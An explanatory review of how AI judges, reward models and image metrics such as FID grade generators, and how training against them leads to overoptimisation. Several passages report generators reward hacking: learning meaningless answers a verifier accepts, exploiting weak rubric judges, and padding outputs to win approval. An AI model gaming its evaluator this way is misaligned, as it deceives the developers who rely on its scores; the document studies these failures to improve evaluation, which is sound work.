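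Whether a judge model detected a wrong answer depended mainly on which model had written it. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

A judge's usefulness depends heavily on how many wrong solutions it rejects. Suppose a generator solves 80 of 100 problems and the judge accepts 76 of the correct solutions. If the judge rejects 68% of the 20 wrong solutions, it accepts about 6 of them, and 92% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it rejects only 17%, it accepts about 17 of them, and 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, barely better than the 80% without a judge.

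The models in that study are old, but its results count against relying on a short chain of judges, because a judge helped stronger generators much less than weaker ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2 shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 on one group of problems.

A judge's overall ability can also be misleading. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had AI-written programs merge time intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals 1–2 and 2–3 should become 1–3, but many of the programs also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found the faulty line in one program, described what it did, and cited it as a reason to give the program a perfect score.

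As the judge in two runs of 96 programs each, Opus gave faulty programs high marks 90 and 93 times. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 4 times in one run. The runs kept the best-scoring programs and built on them, so the counts also reflect selection. When Gozel asked each model to write the program itself, Opus succeeded in one of three attempts and Haiku in all three.

Gozel also had the judge write its own solution before grading the others, and compare them with it. On the interval task, no faulty program then got high marks. On a second task, which neither model had solved in three attempts, the number of faulty programs with high marks rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. The success on the interval task may also have been partly luck, since Opus had rarely solved it before. The study covered only four small tasks, but its advice costs little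 to follow. Before trusting a judge on a task, developers can score a few of the judge's own attempts at it, using checks the judge has never seen. This cost Gozel a few pence.

### What the judge needs to see

Being more capable doesn't help a judge that lacks the evidence it needs. *Rethinking Verifiability* separates two kinds of help. The working behind an answer, a list of tests or another model's criticism only saves the judge effort, because a judge with unlimited time could work it out from the problem and the answer. An answer key is different because the people setting up the check may be unable to produce one themselves.

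Like an answer key, a source document can make checking easier. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant looked up three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, which is understandable, since admitting ignorance is usually a good sign. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

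With only the most relevant 11% of the source, on average, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. More material could even make it less accurate. With a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 for each error-free answer. Adding a correct summary to a news article removed 82% of the precision that the judge had gained from the article, perhaps because it treated legitimate differences between that summary and the one it was checking as errors.

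Narrower questions can make the judge's work easier too. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced one judge of whole proofs with five specialised ones, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. Together they reached an F1 score of 0.93 against human graders, but still missed some subtle points. Debate similarly narrows the judge's work to one disputed step.

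### Where the errors are

Whether checking is easier than producing depends on how an error would come to light:

| How an error comes to light | Examples | What a weaker judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| It is in one place, and the judge can see it there | A Sudoku grid, the factors of a number, a quotation beside its source | Approve or reject the output. An ordinary program is often enough |
| It is hidden, but whoever finds it can point to it | A security flaw, a wrong step in a long proof, a case that a program doesn't handle | Confirm an error that someone reports. Its approval is only as good as the search for errors |
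| It shows only in what happens later | A diet, a business plan, a software design that must be easy to change | Predict the result. Only the outcome can show whether it was right |

A single output can contain errors of all three kinds. On a new website, a broken button is easy to see, a leaked password is hidden, and a design that nobody can maintain may cause no trouble for two years. A judge that is very good at noticing broken buttons may still miss the other two problems.

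Developers can often make hidden errors visible by having the generator do extra work, such as giving a source for each claim, tests for each function or a formal proof, so that the judge has less to do. This doesn't help a judge assess a new diet's long-term effects, because the evidence won't exist until people have followed the diet for years. Developers can compare the judge's predictions with the results of earlier diets, but if the new diet is unlike those, they will have to wait for the trial.

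## What happens when a generator is trained against its judge?

When developers train a generator on a judge's scores, the generator's outputs change in whatever ways raise those scores, including some that have nothing to do with quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The damage depends on how strongly the training pushes up the judge's score. The most extreme experiments skip the generator and change the image pixels directly.

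### Changing the pixels

Barratt and Sharma started with an image of random pixels and chose one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each pixel, they calculated whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the probability that Inception gave to that class. They changed every pixel slightly in that direction, repeated this 100 times, and moved on to the next class. The finished set had an Inception Score of 986 out of a possible 1,000, while real ImageNet photographs scored about 64.

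The method works because the score rewards only confident labels and an even spread over the classes, and cycling through the classes provides both. When Barratt and Sharma also tried starting from pictures made by a GAN instead of noise, the score rose to about 900, although the pictures looked no more natural than before.

Images can get a good FID without looking realistic, even though FID compares them with real ones. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 small images of noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images were still unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for other real photographs. Both scores are inflated because there were so few images, so they aren't comparable with scores based on 50,000.

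Part of the noise images' advantage came from Chen fitting them to the same photographs that FID then compared them with, while the other photographs had not been fitted this way. In a second test that avoided this problem, Chen took the features of real CIFAR-10 images and built an artificial distribution with the same mean and covariance but two separate clusters. With 25,000 fresh samples, the artificial features had an FID of 2.00 and real ones had 1.99.

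A short proof shows that FID always has this blind spot. For any distribution of features that vary at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between them is zero. The second distribution can be a Gaussian if the features don't follow one, or a few separate points if they do.

Measuring more than the mean and covariance shrinks the blind spot but doesn't remove it. Kernel Inception Distance, an alternative to FID, also reflects skew in the features, but it rated Chen's noise images about as close to the reference photographs as real photographs were. Chen proposes a score that combines six statistics, which gave the noise images 17.2 and real photographs 0.86, where higher means further from the reference. But Chen had optimised the images only against FID, so this test doesn't show how well the new score would hold up if images were optimised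 against it.

### Training a generator on FID

Chen's images show that terrible pictures can have a good FID, but a generator trained on FID might still learn to make good pictures. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a practical way to train on FID. A reliable FID needs about 50,000 images, far too many to process at every training step. They therefore kept running averages of the feature statistics over recent images, and used only the current batch of 1,024 to decide how to change the generator's weights. This improved the generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas using the batch alone, without the running averages, worsened it to 3.84.

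FID measures how far a set of images is from the training collection, so a lower score means a closer match. The best generators reached an FID of 0.72, while 50,000 real photographs from outside the collection scored 1.68. Training brought the generators' mean and covariance closer to the collection's than those of the other real photographs were, which doesn't mean that the generated pictures were more realistic than photographs.

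The training did improve the pictures. When 17 people cast 2,929 valid votes, they preferred the trained generators' pictures to those from the original generators in all three families tested, though they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures. The trained generators in this vote had trained on features from Inception and two newer networks together. For generators trained on Inception alone, including those that reached 0.72, the researchers relied on their own inspection of the pictures.

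FID was much less reliable for ranking the trained generators. Yang and colleagues trained copies of one generator on features from different networks and measured the results with six networks. They divided each distance by the distance for real photographs, so a ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training collection as real ones. CLIP provides a useful check because none of these generators trained on it:

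| Networks used in training | FID | Ratio on CLIP | Average ratio on six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training the generator on SigLIP made it much worse by FID but much better by the other measures, and the researchers found that objects in its pictures were better formed. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from pictures with text, which may favour SigLIP in this comparison. But training the generator on MAE, which learned from pictures alone, also lowered the CLIP ratio, to 13.2.

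The researchers then deliberately trained the generator too aggressively, making the training steps a hundred times larger and optimising the Inception Score as well. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, which was still better than the original generator's 3.31. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and its average ratio on the six networks rose to 50.7. Moderate training against the judge had improved the pictures, but this more aggressive training made them worse, which FID alone would not have shown.

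### An adversary for FID

The second view predicts that an adversary would help here, and *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It first showed the problem in ordinary training with Inception as the only judge. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance measured with Inception improved by 29.4%, while the distance measured with CLIP worsened by 8.5%. It also searched for a single noise pattern that would lower an existing generator's FID when added to all its pictures. The pattern it found lowered the FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it was clearly visible.

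AdvFD keeps three fixed networks (Inception, SigLIP and MAE) as judges and adds a fourth that continues to learn. The fourth network starts as a copy of Inception. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep all four networks fixed, and adjust the generator to reduce the distance between real and generated images on their features.
2. Keep the generator fixed, and adjust the fourth network to increase that distance on its own features.

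This resembles the GAN game, except that the adversary changes which features the Fréchet formula compares, instead of estimating whether each picture is real. If the generator makes fur that is too smooth, for example, the second step can make the fourth network more sensitive to texture. The generator then has to improve the fur to reduce the distance.

The fourth network could also inflate the distance by making all its features larger. In the earlier example with one feature, the feature had mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for real images, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 for generated ones, so the distance was 5. Multiplying the feature by 10 would raise the distance to 20² + 10² = 500, even though the images hadn't changed.

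AdvFD prevents this by whitening the features, which shifts and rescales them so that those of real images always have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same adjustment gives the generated images in the example mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so the distance is 5 whether or not the network multiplied the feature by 10. With many features, whitening also removes the correlations between them on real images. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, but without whitening the pictures deteriorated badly and FID rose to 10.69.

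To find out whether the improvement extended beyond the judges used in training, the researchers measured the generators with three other networks: ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The results for the smallest generator of one design also show what the adversary contributed:

| Judges used in training | FID | Average ratio on the three unused networks |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed networks | 1.00 | 8.45 |
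| Three fixed networks, trained for as long as AdvFD takes | 1.71 | 8.63 |
| Three fixed networks and a fixed fourth | 1.62 | 8.71 |
| Three fixed networks and a learning fourth (AdvFD) | 0.79 | 6.03 |

Adding a fourth network helped only when that network was trainable. AdvFD also lowered the ratio for two larger generators of the same design, from 5.46 to 3.20 and from 4.44 to 2.93. The largest generator of another design already had a lower ratio and improved less, from 2.69 to 2.50.

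These results support the second view but also show that an adversary needs careful design. Adding a more conventional GAN discriminator, which judges small patches of each picture, raised the ratio on the unused networks from 8.45 to 8.90. The AdvFD adversary was also less effective when it started from random weights or when the researchers doubled its influence on the generator.

AdvFD also needs checking, which was done here with the three unused networks and by looking at sample pictures. These networks are fixed judges, but they are more trustworthy than the training judges because the generator never trained on their scores. They would become less independent if researchers used them repeatedly to choose AdvFD's settings. They may also miss flaws that people can see. Yang and colleagues held a vote because they suspect that some flaws get past all six networks they used. A similar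 vote on AdvFD's pictures would be better evidence than a score from a seventh network.

### Overoptimising a reward model

For open-ended text, the judge is often a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a generator is optimised harder against such a judge. Human grades were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's preferences, optimised generators against the smaller models, and recorded how the large model scored the generators' outputs.

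The experiments optimised the generator's answers either with reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights, or with best-of-n sampling, which produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the large model's scores rose and then fell while the small models' scores kept rising, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

The amount of optimisation can be measured by the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-n sampling, this is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the large model's score follows a simple curve:

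score = d × (a − b × d)

The constant a determines how quickly the score rises at first, and b how soon it turns down. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the score peaks at d = 5. A worse judge might have b = 0.25, which moves the peak to d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | d | Score if b = 0.1 | Score if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
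| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |
| About 200 billion | 5.00 | 2.50 | −1.25 |

A developer using best-of-n sampling would never reach the peak in practice with the better judge, but with the worse one, choosing from 1,000 answers would already give a worse result than choosing from 150. These values of a and b are only illustrations, but the researchers chose the form of the curve using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

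Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b × ln(d) in place of b × d. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data generally led to better results. A larger generator gained less from the training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. In this experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

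Random error in the reward model explains part of the problem. Suppose its score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects for noise as much as for quality, so only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. But true quality would still rise with the score, so the falls in the experiment need another explanation, such as larger errors on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

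The experiment's main weakness is that it used another model's score as the "true" quality, and people might have noticed a decline earlier or later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model. This suggests that developers can't avoid overoptimisation just by removing the reward model, although the study has a similar weakness because it used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

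### More accurate judges can be worse for training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, gave the judge a much easier job: deciding whether a generator's final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one. Programs with hand-written rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the right ones, often because of differences in format. For instance, such a program may not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours".

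The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the program rejected. The generator trained with this second check averaged 57.3% on a group of mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when the program was the only judge. The researchers then trained the small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of its approvals were right.

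But the more accurate verifier was worse for training. After about 450 rounds, its scores suddenly rose while the generator's real accuracy fell, because the generator had learned to produce meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. Even the best version of the generator, saved before the collapse, averaged only 55.6%. The researchers measured real accuracy with GPT-4o, which was given the correct answers. Its judgments had agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on 1,000 examples.

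The original small model caused no such collapse, although separate tests showed it was also easy to fool. The researchers suspect their generator wasn't capable enough to discover the judge's weaknesses. One successful training run is therefore limited evidence that a judge is safe to use with a stronger generator.

A verifier that gave its verdict directly, without first writing out its reasoning, did better. Almost no deliberate attempts to fool it succeeded, and when the researchers trained a generator against it, the verifier's scores stayed very close to GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. This is plausible, but they trained a generator against only one verifier of this kind.

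### Training on a rubric

Many tasks have no known answer for a verifier to check against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator trained to answer medical and scientific questions. A language-model judge decided which requirements in each question's rubric the answer met. The paper compares a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies checked the results but took no part in the training.

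Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of the medical requirements, and the stronger judge on 92%. This difference had a large effect. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the requirements that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three models rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The starting share may be high partly because newly marked requirements include borderline cases on which the judge's verdict changes easily, but that doesn't explain why the share rose so much with the weak judge.

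The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers. The generator trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although the judge's scores for it had kept rising. The generator trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, treated an implied point as if it were stated, or accepted something on topic that wasn't what the rubric asked for. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

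Even a reliable judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Leading models preferred the generator trained with the stronger judge to the original when they compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without them. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which may have encouraged the generator to make more claims than it could get right.

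The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the generator learns what the rubric requires. In all four training runs, it closely followed the scores from the three leading models and peaked at about the same time. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, though it would not reveal problems with the rubric itself.

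### Why one weakness can spread

Suppose two judges each wrongly approve 5% of answers. One makes scattered mistakes, and the other approves any answer that contains a certain phrase. Their measured accuracy could be the same, but the second judge would probably be much worse for training, because the generator could learn to use the phrase in every answer.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports this idea with experiments in which a program checks the answers. A generator uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding a trick on one question can make it more common on others. Tricks that worked on more questions led to more reward hacking, and this effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. Whether hacking grew or shrank overall also depended on the size of the training steps. Choosing a program over a learned verifier, as in the fourth view, therefore doesn't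 remove the danger if the program checks only part of what developers want.

Developers can repair a weakness once they know about it. Researchers training an agent with the judge for *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents in changing simulated environments, found that the agent had learned to get approval by submitting needlessly complicated material. They added a check on style, which stopped this in later experiments. They also tested the judge by altering correct actions, some in ways that should change the verdict and some in ways that should not. Such tests are useful, but they cover only the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

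Information from outside the judge can also keep training from going wrong. In a language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell. A correction based on audits reversed the fall.

### Reward models trained to resist attacks

Developers can also prepare a reward model by training it on examples designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared generators trained with these reward models to generators trained with ordinary ones. A language-model judge preferred the answers from the first group. Those generators had also changed less from the original model, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

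The reward model with the most adversarial training was less accurate than the ordinary one on standard test data, yet it produced a better generator. Together with Huang and colleagues' result, this suggests that choosing a judge for training by its ordinary accuracy can be misleading. The evidence is weaker than for AdvFD, because a language model decided which generator was better and may have shared some of the reward models' preferences. Unlike in AdvFD, the adversarial training ended before the generator was trained, so the reward model could not adapt to new tricks that the generator discovered later.

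### Measuring and training require different tests

A random sample can show whether a judge is accurate enough to measure a generator. Developers who plan to train the generator on the judge's scores also need to attack the judge before training and keep checking it during training.

Selection falls between these two uses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that choosing the best of several answers also optimises an imperfect score. Developers do the same when they use a score to choose a model's settings or decide when to stop training, which Barratt and Sharma warned about with the Inception Score.

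Choosing between versions of a generator by a judge's scores usually does limited harm if it is done only a few times. Suppose several versions are equally good, and the judge's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of 10 versions will appear about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-scoring of 1,000 about 3.2 points better. A developer can correct for this by choosing the version with one judge and measuring its quality with another, provided the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

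## How much human labelling can a judge save?

A judge could save nearly all the human labelling if a few hundred human labels were enough to show that it agrees with people, since it could then grade everything else. Whether they are enough depends on what the agreement figure means and whether the agreement holds for the outputs a developer wants to grade next.

### What an agreement figure means

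Suppose people and a judge compare the same pairs of answers, agree on 80% of them, and each choose the first answer in 70% of pairs. If their choices were independent, both would choose the first answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% of pairs by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a judge achieves:

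kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A useless judge that always picked the first answer would agree with people on 70% of these pairs, but its kappa would be 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. The judges made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, whose labels are people's preferences, and JudgeBench and RewardBench, whose labels mark one answer as the better. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement.

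Chance explains only part of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. If the three verdicts (first, second or tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap seems to come from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Assuming again that the verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same agreement between GPT-4 and people in 2023 when they counted ties, and people agreed with one another only 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45. People's preferences on MT-Bench are therefore too inconsistent for any judge to match closely, so the low kappas aren't evidence that judges are worse than people on it.

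MT-Bench is a poor test for telling good judges from mediocre ones. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues report a largest shift of 14 places, although their detailed results show 15: Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so some judges may do better in normal use.

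A judge that gives the same verdicts when a test is repeated can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same pairs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it picked the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. The researchers had shown it every pair in both orders, so a fair judge would have picked each position close to 50% of the time.

Earlier judges tended to prefer longer answers, but this well-known bias had almost disappeared in the 21 judges tested. For all of them, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length.

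The human labels may also reflect superficial features of the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple predictors using only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with those votes fairly often without understanding much. The researchers also edited scientific claims and had seven judges grade them before and after. The judges correctly kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the style. When an edit made the claim go further than its evidence, they should have changed their verdict, but did so only 31.9% of the time.

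### Close comparisons

Developers often want to know only which of two models is better. A judge can rank models correctly while misjudging many individual answers, as long as its mistakes affect all the models alike. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which a judge's ranking matched the human ranking perfectly, although agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure.

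But a judge may also rank models correctly because they differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more systems of varied quality raises the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one, even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared popular automatic leaderboards with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.87, meaning the two rankings put about 93% of pairs of models in the same order. For pairs less than two points apart on AlpacaEval, tau was only 0.20, or about 60% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Recent papers report improvements of roughly two points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, another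 leaderboard, tau fell from 0.77 to 0.21 for differences of that size.

Some of this fall is unavoidable because people's votes can't reliably separate nearly equal models either. The leaderboards also date from May 2024. Still, according to the study, more than 90% of recent papers on training models from preferences reported only AlpacaEval results. Researchers were therefore relying on the judge for comparisons its validation hadn't covered.

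### How judges age

Human labels also go out of date as the models being graded improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges fine-tuned for the task. They divided nine generators into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. The judges had to pick the correct solution from two by the same generator.

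The researchers trained nine judges, using three methods on each of three models, with only solutions from the weaker group as training data. All nine were less accurate on the stronger group's solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on solutions from the stronger group improved accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The judges seem to have had trouble with whatever kind of solution they hadn't trained on. It can't just be that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, because eight of the nine retrained judges did worse on the weaker group's solutions than on the stronger group's. The judges had even more trouble with new questions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points.

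These judges were small, and the accuracy of a large general-purpose model with no special training may change differently as the models it checks improve. But judges like these need newly labelled outputs repeatedly. The researchers could retrain theirs with little human effort because the problems had known answers. For summaries or medical advice, people would have to label a new set of outputs each time. Developers can train the old judge further instead of starting again. For two of the three models, this worked about as well as training a new judge on the stronger group's solutions.

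### Correcting a judge's scores

A judge's errors can cause it to rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 80 right, and then grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model X gets the same 80 right and 10 more, so it disagrees with the judge on 10 questions and scores 90. Model Y gets those 90 right and 5 more, so it disagrees on 15 and scores 85. Y is better than X but scores lower, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions when every graded model is right on all the questions the judge gets right.

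A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers, it could score one model up to 15 points too high and the other up to 15 points too low. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, a developer could trust its ranking only if the two scores differed by more than 30 points. To reliably rank models whose scores differ by 2 points, the judge would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time.

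Instead of looking for a better judge, developers can measure its average error and subtract it. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the judge grades a large number of answers, N, and both people and the judge grade a smaller random sample of n answers. Write h for a human grade and j for the judge's grade, each 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The estimated share of good answers is:

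estimate = average of j over the N answers + average of (h − j) over the n answers

Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, it approves 164 (82%), while people approve 146 (73%). The judge's approval rate is 9 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 80 − 9 = 71%.

The judge approved slightly more of the 200 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain a few too many good answers. The correction adjusts for this, which makes 71% a better estimate than people's own average of 73%.

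The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, provided that the sample is random and the human grades are correct. But if the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with the human grades, using them adds noise. A developer can therefore take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the average human grade. Equal weights would give 72% in the example. With the best possible weights, the combined estimate is never less precise than the average human grade alone.

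A judge's average error may differ from one model to the next, so developers have to measure it again for each model. At 200 human labels per model, comparing ten models would take 2,000.

### At most half the labels

How many labels the correction saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and people's. Even with an unlimited supply of free judge scores, the share of human labels a developer still needs is at least 1 − ρ². Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method using the same random samples can do better when grades are simply good or bad:

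| Correlation between judge and people | Human labels needed for the precision of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels then needs at least 500, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

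An example shows why. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times. A judge that approved every answer without reading it would do just as well. The judge has made 10 errors, as many as there are wrong answers to find, and the saving depends on where those errors fall:

| The judge's 10 errors | Human labels needed for the precision of 1,000 |
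|---|---|
| It approves all 10 wrong answers | 1,000 |
| It approves 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones | about 800 |
| It rejects 10 correct answers, as well as all 10 wrong ones | about 560 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers that the judge rejects are correct. People still have to measure how many of its rejections are false alarms, which takes nearly as much work as measuring the model directly. If the model and the judge were both more accurate, the number of labels needed in the best case would get closer to 500 but never fall below it.

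The saving can be much smaller when the judge and the model make similar mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that if the model correctly answers every two-choice question that the judge does, as in the example of X and Y, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to about 890 at best.

In practice, the savings were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was below half, and often far less, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also below half when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model to which the proof doesn't apply. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the best possible saving was close to half for some models but never more. In earlier studies that the researchers reviewed, adding a judge was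 rarely more useful than adding 50% more labels. At that rate, a developer would need about 670 labels instead of 1,000.

Dorner and colleagues also looked for ways around the limit. One was to have the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no. This helped, but the saving stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the model it graded. Another was to treat each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the saving didn't exceed half in any subject.

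The proof covers only methods whose estimates are right on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows a small bias in order to reduce random error. It starts from the judge's two error rates. Suppose a judge flags 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 20% of good answers. If it flags 26% of a model's answers, the true failure rate must be (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%.

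With few human labels, developers know these error rates only roughly, and a small mistake in them can greatly distort the estimated failure rate. Shen and colleagues therefore use the labelled answers to limit each rate to a plausible range, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but they are modest compared with the hope of replacing most human labels.

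### What comparisons can't reveal

These corrections all need human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers who suspect a bias, such as a preference for elaborate answers, cannot estimate its size and remove it using only the judge's own comparisons, however many the judge makes.

They start from a standard statistical model of comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, and add two kinds of bias. Let θ be an answer's quality, and let x be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. The chance that the judge prefers answer a to answer b, when it sees a first, depends on this total:

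total = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here c is the judge's bonus for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. The logistic function turns the total into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 2 becomes 88%.

Now choose any number δ, add it to the quality of every elaborate answer, and subtract it from the bonus c. The new total is:

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ

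The terms with δ cancel, leaving the original total, so the probability of every possible verdict is unchanged. A case with one elaborate answer and one plain one, and with κ set to 0, shows why this matters:

| | If the judge is biased | If the judge is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A, which is elaborate | 1 | 3 |
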